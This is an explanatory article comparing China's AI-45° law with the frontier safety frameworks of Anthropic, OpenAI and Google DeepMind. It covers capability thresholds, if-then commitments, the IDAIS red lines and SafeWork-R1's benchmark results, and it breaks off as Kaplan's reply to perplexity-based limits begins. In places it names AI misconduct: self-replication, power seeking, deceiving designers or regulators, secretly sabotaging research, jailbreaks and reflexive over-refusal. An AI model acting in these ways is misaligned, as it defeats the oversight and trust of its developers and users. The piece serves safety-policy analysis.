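# China's AI-45° law compared with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

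## Two ways to tie AI safety to AI capability

In December 2024, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed the AI-45° law, the principle that the safety of AI systems should improve at the same rate as their capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would follow a straight line at 45 degrees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead tie safety to specific dangerous abilities. Each has published a policy that describes abilities a future model might have and the protections the company will need if a model turns out to have them.

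Both approaches respond to much the same worry, that AI will become more powerful faster than anyone learns to make it safe. The AI-45° law calls for every gain in capability to be matched by an equal gain in safety, so a developer has to be able to measure both. A conditional policy lets a developer carry on as before until a model reaches a certain level of capability, when the developer must add much more protection at once. This requires a reliable way to tell when a model has reached that level, but no overall measure of safety.

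### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Google DeepMind calls its most powerful foundation models "frontier models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose system trained on very broad data that developers can put to many uses. The models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Frontier models have no fixed boundary as a class, and a model at the frontier this year will probably look ordinary next year.

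The risks at issue are the extreme ones. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it defined catastrophic risks as those in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. People might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own in ways its designers never intended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the term more loosely. It gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and uses the term in its plain meaning, regardless of how a particular statute defines it.

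OpenAI uses the term "severe harm". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These policies therefore exclude much of what people mean by AI safety. For example, OpenAI deals with political persuasion through other rules, and Anthropic leaves wider effects on society to its usage policy and separate research.

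### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

A capability threshold is a developer's advance description of an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example. Suppose a model could coach a would-be terrorist through making a chemical or biological weapon, as a human expert might. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would be over the threshold if its coaching gave that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

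An evaluation tests whether a model has reached a threshold, or how far it is from it. The ideal test here would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins for the hardest laboratory steps, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert advise novices over chat to learn where expert help matters most, then build quicker tests from the transcripts. Karnofsky wrote that, as of 2024, most evaluations were simpler still, with testers asking the model questions about biology and chemistry.

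If a model does badly on such a test, whose questions are easier than the real task, it probably cannot coach a novice through that task. A model that does well may or may not be able to. A bad result is informative only if the testers got the best out of the model, because better prompts, extra tools or further training can bring out abilities that a first round missed. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorized similar problems. To allow for these errors, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest the model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

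A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some safeguards govern how a model is used. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. The two kinds depend on each other, because anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to undo the refusal training.

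A model well over a capability threshold can still go on sale if its safeguards are strong enough, because safeguards mostly limit what people can get the model to do, or what it has the chance to do, rather than what it is capable of. Developers test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities, commonly through red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model despite its protections.

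### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. In the weapons example, a developer would promise to offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it. The promise to delay matters because without it, a company that misses its own deadline for safeguards has no stated reason to stop.

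The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing to deploy or scale up would be too dangerous. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things:

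- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- the protections that current models need;
- evaluations that catch early warning signs;
- a response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up;
- accountability, so that outsiders can see whether the developer keeps its word.

Anthropic had adopted the first policy of this type a week earlier, on 19 September 2023, and credited ARC Evals with the idea. Karnofsky, who worked on it with METR in 2023, explained it to a policy audience in September 2024, when the phrase "if-then commitments" was already in use. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged the major AI companies to lay out if-then commitments promptly, to serve until regulation was complete. Three of the 25 co-authors were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the conditional approach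 has had Chinese support from early on.

Conditional commitments are appealing partly because people can agree on what should trigger safeguards without agreeing on how soon models will become dangerous. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards to come into force soon, while those who think the danger is remote will expect the developer to run some tests and otherwise carry on. A commitment also gives a company's security and safety teams a target to plan and hire for.

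The people who developed the idea did not think it would be enough. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks and meant them as a first step toward regulation. Karnofsky warned against expecting such promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having, through that marriage, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) Both also allowed for a way out of the commitments. In METR's version, a developer might keep scaling if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent it, but it would have to state publicly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic cited a related reason, its competitors' conduct, when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026.

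### The Seoul commitments

The conditional approach became an international pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to say what they would do if a model exceeded them. In the extreme case they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which on paper makes the pledge a strict if-then commitment.

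Not all signatories followed through. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published none by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is partly why a comparison with China has to start from a research laboratory's texts rather than a company's policy.

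Lawmakers have started to require the safety frameworks that the companies first introduced voluntarily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds, but it leaves them a lot of freedom over where to set them.

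### The five texts

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the principle on 24 December 2024. All four co-authors worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one, Bowen Zhou, also worked at Tsinghua. They intended their "yellow line", an early-warning mark short of catastrophic danger, to complement and extend policies such as Anthropic's, so they did not present the AI-45° principle as a rival to if-then commitments.

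In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It turns the diagonal into zones of risk, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk.

**The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)** is the safety framework of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023 and describes version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Four smaller revisions followed, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In that version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

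**The Preparedness Framework.** The first version of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Version 2, of 15 April 2025, has two levels: models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models with Critical capability need them during development too. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 version, and no replacement had appeared by early December. A separate document that OpenAI (2026) issued in May, based on the Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets its legal duties.

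Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its **Frontier Safety Framework** on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in February and September 2025, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels.

### Four questions for texts of different kinds

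These five texts are of three kinds. The AI-45° paper is a position paper in which four researchers argue for how the whole field should develop. The Shanghai risk framework offers a method to developers in general and binds only those that adopt it. The RSP, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework are rules that three companies wrote for themselves about their own models and can rewrite.

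If Anthropic leaves a pause out of its policy, it has decided not to promise one. Yang and colleagues had no frontier product to pause and no authority over anyone who did, so the lack of a promise in their paper tells us little about what they would want developers to do. A company can also be caught breaking its own rules, whereas a developer that ignores a principle addressed to the whole field breaks no commitment of its own.

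With that caution, the comparison puts four questions to each approach:

1. What level of capability or risk calls for stronger protection?
2. Which safeguards must then be in place?
3. Who judges whether a developer has complied?
4. Does anyone commit to halting development if the safeguards are not ready?

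## What the AI-45° law says

Yang and colleagues graph their principle with the capability of AI systems on the horizontal axis and their safety on the vertical axis. They do not expect development to stay exactly on the 45-degree diagonal and allow a flexible range around it, but they do not say how wide the range is. They think the field is currently well below the line because capability has advanced faster than safety, and they call the result "crippled AI".

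The AI-45° law is a recommendation for how AI should develop, which its authors made because they think AI is developing differently. Despite its name, it has no legal force. It also does not describe how AI actually develops, unlike the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it.

### Bowen Zhou's speech of July 2024

Bowen Zhou, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and one of the paper's four authors, presented the principle before the paper appeared, on 4 July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024) reported the speech in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy") for the *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai newspaper. Zhou showed a graph with the same two axes. He said that capability was growing exponentially, while safety work such as red teaming, safety labels and guardrails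 was fragmented, and developers tended to add it afterwards. He called this kind of development "lame" and blamed a gap in investment, saying that safety research lagged in talent, computing power and commercial incentives and was less systematic.

Zhou wanted a body of techniques that would put safety first and still let performance improve over the long term. In the long run, AI should develop roughly along the diagonal. Short-term fluctuations were acceptable, but AI should not stay below the line for long, or above it for long, since that would hold back development and industrial use. In the Chinese sentence, this reason seems to apply only to staying above the line. In the English version in Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), it applies to both.

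*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the laboratory, co-written by Zhou, says that staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues goals its makers did not intend, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". The first outcome is much worse than the second, which a symmetrical diagonal does not show. A developer unsure of its position would therefore do better to err on the upper side.

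The upper limit has no equivalent in the if-then approach, where a company can exceed its promised safeguards without breaking a commitment. It is also unclear how a field above the line should respond. It could return to the line by speeding up capability or by neglecting safety, but Zhou was almost certainly not recommending neglect. The limit makes more sense as a warning against holding back useful systems until their safety is perfect.

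Zhou's more recent remarks fit that reading. At the July 2026 conference, Zhou compared AI development to climbing a mountain, as 范 and 江 (2026) reported in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* ("Zhou Bowen: China shows the responsibility of a major power in global AI governance"). Zhou said climbers should secure their footing at every step, neither ignoring danger to reach the top nor standing still for the sake of safety. Zhou offered this image as an alternative to a tug-of-war between development and safety. Chinese state policy also pairs these two aims.

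The laboratory has kept the principle largely unchanged. *SafeWork-R1*, its 2025 report on the model of the same name, describes the law as "a guiding principle for AI development". The October 2026 monograph *Physical AI* again permits short-term fluctuations as long as neither safety nor capability persistently outpaces the other. Zhou's complaint has also changed little. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that Zhou, writing in the magazine of China's internet regulator, criticized companies for building models first and adding guardrails later.

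### The red lines and the yellow line

Below the diagonal, Yang and colleagues draw a yellow line and, further down, a red one. The red line stands for catastrophic outcomes that AI must never bring about. To define these outcomes, Yang and colleagues turn to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed a statement on red lines at the Beijing meeting in March 2024, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

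IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** unless humans explicitly approve and help, no system should be able to make copies of itself or upgrade itself.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
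- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The signatories made no exception for systems that are otherwise very safe. They would also require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs could serve as evidence.

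Yang and colleagues meant the yellow line to complement policies such as Anthropic's. Their description of it is close to a passage in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which scientists signed in Venice three months before the paper came out. The IDAIS website lists Chao Yang and Chaochao Lu, two of the paper's four authors, among the signatories, along with Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

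The Venice statement defines an early-warning threshold as a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Limited testing is enough below the threshold, but above it the developer should submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. The signatories said this builds on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies, which also make safety requirements depend on a model's capabilities.

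The AI-45° paper therefore contains something very like an if-then rule, and a developer could improve safety all along while also adding heavier checks at the yellow line. The meaning of the yellow line is less clear. On the graph it lies below the diagonal, so a system reaches it when its safety falls too far behind its capability. Sun and colleagues also use it as a warning that capability is beginning to outpace safety. In the Venice statement, however, a model reaches the threshold through its capability alone. A model that could help design a biological weapon but has excellent safeguards would be over the Venice threshold, but it could still be on the graph's diagonal, well clear of the yellow line.

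### The Causal Ladder

The diagonal shows how much safety is needed but gives no idea of how to produce it. For that, Yang and colleagues propose the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of task. The name is a tribute to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "ladder of causation" rises from noticing that two things go together, to changing one and watching the other, to imagining what would have happened if things had been different. The Causal Ladder has three layers that roughly follow Pearl's:

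| Layer | Idea | One technique |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | The model imitates behavior that people approve of | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare a model's answers, and developers train it toward the ones they prefer |
| Intervenable | People can look into a system, find what causes its behavior and change it | Mechanistic interpretability: researchers trace a behavior to particular parts of the network and alter them |
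| Reflectable | The system examines the effects and risks of its own actions | Counterfactual reasoning: the system works out what would happen if it acted differently |

The bottom layer is called "approximate" because, as Sun and colleagues describe it, this kind of alignment is static and based on correlations. It protects against known risks but needs constant updating as people find new ways around it. In the 2024 speech, Zhou said most current work was still on this layer, with some attempts at the second, and that a real balance between safety and performance would require the third.

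The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness, based on what people trust a system to do: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. At the lowest level, people can rely on a system to take in information correctly, and at the highest, to work with people and other AI systems. Sun and colleagues have a different set of five levels, which extends the Causal Ladder itself by keeping alignment and intervention and splitting reflection into three stages. In those stages, a system first imitates safe behavior, then adapts its own safety mechanisms as it meets new threats, and finally proves mathematically that its safety guarantees hold.

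Both sets of levels rank kinds of safety without quantifying how much safety each provides. A laboratory that moves from preference training to interpretability has moved up a level, but nobody can tell how far that moves it up the graph's vertical axis.

### A slope and a staircase

Formulas make the difference between the two approaches easier to see. The ones below are a simplified interpretation, and neither the Shanghai authors nor the companies use them. Let C stand for capability and S for safety, both measured as numbers. The AI-45° law then requires that

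|S − C| ≤ d

where d is the greatest distance from the diagonal that the law permits. As short deviations are acceptable, the condition should apply to an average over some period, though Zhou did not say how long that period is.

An if-then commitment starts from a series of capability thresholds, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with its own safeguards. For each threshold Tₖ, the rule is:

if C ≥ Tₖ, then the safeguards Sₖ must be in place.

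In this rule Sₖ is a list of measures, such as misuse filters and protection for the model's weights, so nobody has to express safety as a number. C is also narrower than in the first formula. It covers ability in one dangerous field at a time, such as biology or hacking. If a model gets much better at translating poetry, it moves to the right on the Shanghai graph, and the AI-45° law, read literally, requires more safety to match, even though the model has crossed no threshold in an if-then policy.

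Suppose that d is 10 and that a developer has set one threshold, at a capability of 60. Under the AI-45° law, a model with a capability of 40 needs a safety score between 30 and 50, and one with a capability of 59 needs a score between 49 and 69, so the minimum rises with every gain in capability. Under the if-then rule, the developer needs no new safeguards as capability rises from 40 to 59, but needs the whole list at 60.

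With fixed thresholds, a lot depends on telling 59 from 60, which is why Karnofsky wanted developers to act some way before the threshold. Any single measurement matters less under the 45° line, but developers have to measure capability and safety continuously and in comparable units.

The principle is usually summarized as safety and capability improving "at the same rate", but under the first formula, that would keep the gap between them the same. A field that starts 30 points below the diagonal would still be 30 points below it in ten years. To reach the line, safety has to improve faster than capability for a while. Yang and colleagues believe that safety is already far behind, so the usual summary understates how fast it would need to improve.

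### "The same rate" depends on the units

Capability and safety have no common unit, unlike the two axes of a map, which are both in kilometers, so the 45-degree angle depends on the scale someone chooses for each axis.

Suppose the best models' score on a capability test rises from 40 to 60 out of 100 over one year, and they start that year at 20 out of 100 on a safety test. How much must their safety score rise to keep pace?

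| Way of measuring | Capability | Required safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal points | 40 to 60, up 20 points | 40 |
| Equal percentages | 40 to 60, up 50 percent | 30 |
| Equal points, with the capability test marked out of 200 | 80 to 120, up 40 points | 60 |
| Equal percentages, ignoring the 20 capability points that guessing would earn | 20 to 40, up 100 percent | 40 |

The models are the same in every row. A safety score of 35 at the end of the year would satisfy the law under the second way of measuring but not under the other three.

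The choice of scale matters even more for quantities that grow exponentially, as Zhou said capability does. Suppose capability is measured by the longest task a model can complete, and this grows from 1 hour to 4 hours in the first year and to 16 hours in the second. The gain in hours is 3 in the first year and 12 in the second, so safety has to improve four times as fast in the second year. If the gain is counted in doublings instead, it is two each year, and safety can improve at a steady pace. The AI-45° law can therefore be close to impossible to follow or fairly easy, depending on the scale.

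Safety scores often have a ceiling as well. A model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests can gain at most one more point, however capable it becomes. Raising the rate from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than a point on the graph but prevents 90 percent of the remaining failures.

Sun and colleagues point out that leading models score much higher on capability than on safety, and conclude that safety is lagging. They may well be right, but the comparison shows this only if a point on one scale is equivalent to a point on the other, and they give no reason to think it is.

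If-then commitments avoid the problem. If a developer changes the capability scale, the threshold and the models' scores change together, so the same models exceed the threshold as before. The developer needs a test for each threshold and a way to check each safeguard, but never has to compare the two. Someone still has to choose the threshold, which may be as arbitrary as choosing units, but at least that choice is explicit.

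Safety and capability can be compared by how much money is spent on each. Zhou's speech was largely about unequal investment, and the IDAIS signatories in Beijing called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Outsiders could check compliance with such a rule if the budgets were public. But the rule would govern spending rather than results, and a dollar spent on safety may produce more or less progress than a dollar spent on capability.

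If capability keeps rising and safety does not improve at all, development is moving away from the AI-45° law's diagonal, whatever units are used to measure the two. In less extreme cases, the law gives a direction but no test of whether a developer has followed it.

### Does the law allow danger to grow?

Even with perfect units, the law sets no upper limit on capability. A system with very high capability and very high safety satisfies it just as well as a weak system with modest protections, but might be far more dangerous. Suppose one model lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests, and each of these does $1,000 of damage. Its successor lets through only 1 in 1,000, but each does $1 million of damage because the model is so much more capable. The failure rate has fallen by 90%, while the average damage per harmful request has risen from $10 to $1,000.

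The natural reply is that the red lines set an absolute limit, so no amount of safety elsewhere would make it acceptable for an AI system to help design a biological weapon or copy itself without permission. This is a good reply if the red lines are the five IDAIS prohibitions, because they rule out the worst outcomes whatever a system's position on the graph.

The graph itself supports the reply less well. The red line lies below the diagonal, so a system that stays on the diagonal can never reach it, however powerful the system becomes. The red line is therefore another limit on how far safety may fall behind capability. Only the prohibitions can limit the harm such a system does, and they cover only the dangers they name. A model like the successor in the example, which might do its damage through thousands of ordinary frauds, could cause more harm every year without violating any of the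 five prohibitions.

The wording is also open to dispute. Three of the prohibitions concern what a system is "able to" do. "System" could mean the underlying model, in which case developers must not build a model with those abilities at all. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website supports this reading by describing the statement as a call to prohibit the development of such systems. "System" could also mean the model together with its safeguards, in which case a developer might be allowed to build the model as long as the safeguards reliably held. That reading brings the red lines much closer to the companies' policies, which permit dangerous abilities behind strong enough safeguards.

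Sun and colleagues offer a stricter version of the principle that answers the objection more directly. They define a "safety margin", 𝕄, as a set of conditions under which a system counts as safe, and require every new version of the system to stay within it. In their notation, Aₜ ∈ 𝕄 at every step t from some starting point onward, where Aₜ is the system at step t. They hypothesize that developers can build a first system within the margin, and that there is a way to upgrade any system within the margin so that the next version is also within it. If both hypotheses hold, all later systems are safe by induction.

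That condition doesn't depend on capability, so a more powerful system is allowed no more danger than a weaker one. The proof is valid, but the second hypothesis assumes that developers can keep making a system more powerful without ever making it unsafe, which is most of what anyone would want to know. Sun and colleagues plan for the possibility that this hypothesis fails. If a system crosses a red line or meets a danger its current safeguards don't cover, it would halt, and they would redefine the margin and rebuild from components they still trust.

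## Measuring whether safety keeps pace with capability

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released SafeWork-R1, a model that takes text and images and reasons in writing before it answers. The laboratory tested successive versions during training and plotted each version's safety score against its capability score. Yang and colleagues had sketched the same axes without test results. Both scores rose, and the laboratory's report, *SafeWork-R1*, presents this as the AI-45° law in practice.

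### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it four more stages of training:

1. The model learned to reason at length by imitating worked solutions, many of them from more capable models.
2. Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, gets a score for each and shifts toward the kind that score well. The researchers trained general ability first, then safety, values and general ability together.
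3. Another round of reinforcement learning favored shorter reasoning.
4. In the last round, the model learned to look things up and to state how confident it was in its answer.

The order of training in the second stage matters for the AI-45° law. The researchers had noticed that models tend to lose their safety training when later trained on harder tasks, so they trained the model on the hard tasks first. They also found that general ability helps with safety, because a more capable model is better at recognizing what a request involves. Reasoning models often reach a safe answer through unsafe reasoning, so the third stage shortened the reasoning to leave less room for this.

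A program can check the answer to a math problem but not whether a reply is safe, so the laboratory trained three other models, called verifiers, to do the scoring. The safety verifier was trained largely on 45,000 examples combining images and text. Human annotators sorted the responses into categories, including "unnecessary refusal", so a model could not earn a high score by refusing everything. The value verifier was trained on 80,000 examples of moral and social situations to classify responses as good or bad. The knowledge verifier gives lower scores to lucky guesses, meaning correct answers that the model is not confident about.

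The laboratory also applied the method to three other base models, with 7 to 78 billion parameters, and reports that safety and capability rose together in all of them.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives the results on five of the safety and value benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Refuse harmful requests that come with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
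| MSSBench | Notice when a picture makes an ordinary request dangerous | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Avoid a harmful answer when text and image are harmless separately but not together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answer harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Stay harmless when Chinese-language prompts try to provoke bad behavior | 39.1 | 65.3 |

On a sixth benchmark, a set of moral questions with pictures, SafeWork-R1 improved on two tasks and got worse on the third.

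The laboratory's headline figure is an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks. This is almost certainly a relative gain, because SIUO is the only benchmark in the table that rose by more than 46 points. The average score on the first four benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 89.2. That same improvement can be reported as 25.8 points, as 41% of the starting average, or as 54% if the four benchmarks' relative gains are averaged.

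SafeWork-R1 scored on average 13.45% higher than its base model on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, exam questions and instruction following. This is evidence against the common worry that safety training makes a model less useful, but it is weaker than it looks because the base model had none of the extra training, including the training that drew on stronger models. The same training without the safety part might have raised general ability further.

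Going by the two headline percentages, safety rises about three and a half times as much as capability, which is an angle of about 74 degrees on a graph of safety against capability. This is the right direction for a model that starts below the diagonal. But the laboratory counts it as achieving the law simply because both scores went up, and any angle between 0 and 90 degrees would meet that standard.

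The laboratory also tested SafeWork-R1 against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In attacks spread over several messages, 90.2 percent of its responses were harmless, compared with 60.6 percent for the base model and 81.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the responses were judged by the safety verifier, the same model that SafeWork-R1 had been trained to score well with. On the laboratory's own test set, that verifier was right 86 percent of the time. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful, and they acknowledge this as a limit of the method. The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 90 percent.

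### What the safety scores leave out

The laboratory uses "safety" to cover values and trustworthiness as well. Its benchmarks mostly measure refusals, including excessive ones, and moral judgment. It also tested one kind of honesty by counting how often a model with search access was confident and wrong. For the smallest SafeWork-R1 model, confident wrong answers fell from 50 percent of answers to 2 percent, although the model still got only 29 percent of the questions right.

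All of these tests measure how a model responds to a user. They do not measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon if its refusals failed, which developers test separately. They also do not measure whether a thief could steal the weights, since that depends on the company's security, not the model. An AI agent that secretly sabotaged its developer's research could still refuse every harmful request from the public. These dangers matter most for catastrophic risk, so a model can score much higher on this safety axis without posing much less of that risk.

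### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Some safety benchmarks also closely track general capability, so ordinary capability gains can be presented as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing*. They combined each language model's scores on standard capability tests into one number, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it across many models. Many benchmarks followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. More capable models did worse on others, such as a test that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

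A safety benchmark that closely tracks capability is a serious problem for the AI-45° law. If safety scores from such a benchmark are plotted against capability, every new model will land near the same straight line, so developers would satisfy the law without doing any safety research.

Results that the Shanghai researchers published a year later show how much depends on the benchmark. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its more capable successor GPT-4.1:

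| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO, harmless answers | 51.8% | 92.9% |
| FLAMES, harmless answers | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| Confident wrong answers when searching | 28% | 46% |

Safety improved greatly by the first measure, fell slightly by the second, and fell sharply by the third. Someone could therefore use SIUO to show that OpenAI was following the diagonal, or the last row to show that it wasn't.

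A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores rise with capability. If a model gives fewer dangerous answers because it understands the questions better, its users are safer. But such a benchmark does not measure whether safety research is keeping up, and Bowen Zhou's original complaint was that this research was being neglected.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

The capability axis became a public issue in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared metric called perplexity and other measurements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

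On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

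Altman and Brockman's proposal has the form of an if-then commitment, but its thresholds concern general intelligence, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with particular dangers. Much like the AI-45° law, the proposal allows a developer more capability as safety improves. Altman and Brockman do not share Zhou's concern about too much safety, so their proposal covers only the lower half of the law's band around the diagonal.

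In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve can still stop a developer whose safeguards do not improve. It is fairer as a description of the text so far because, as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman name no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a laboratory that breaks the rules.

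### How perplexity works

Developers train a large language model in two main steps. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning and other methods then teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as its developer wants. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text.

The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

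perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among four tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. "Pretraining loss" is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both. The loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

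Perplexity scores for different companies' models are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another model splits the same passage into eight tokens and also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, or 2, which looks much better than the first model's score even though it predicted the passage no better. Researchers can correct for differences in tokens, but differences in training data are harder to deal with. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests starting with trends within one company's models.

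Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power, the usual stand-in for capability in regulation, because better pretraining methods lower perplexity even when computing power stays the same. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves") reported. These included models that advanced the frontier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

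### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

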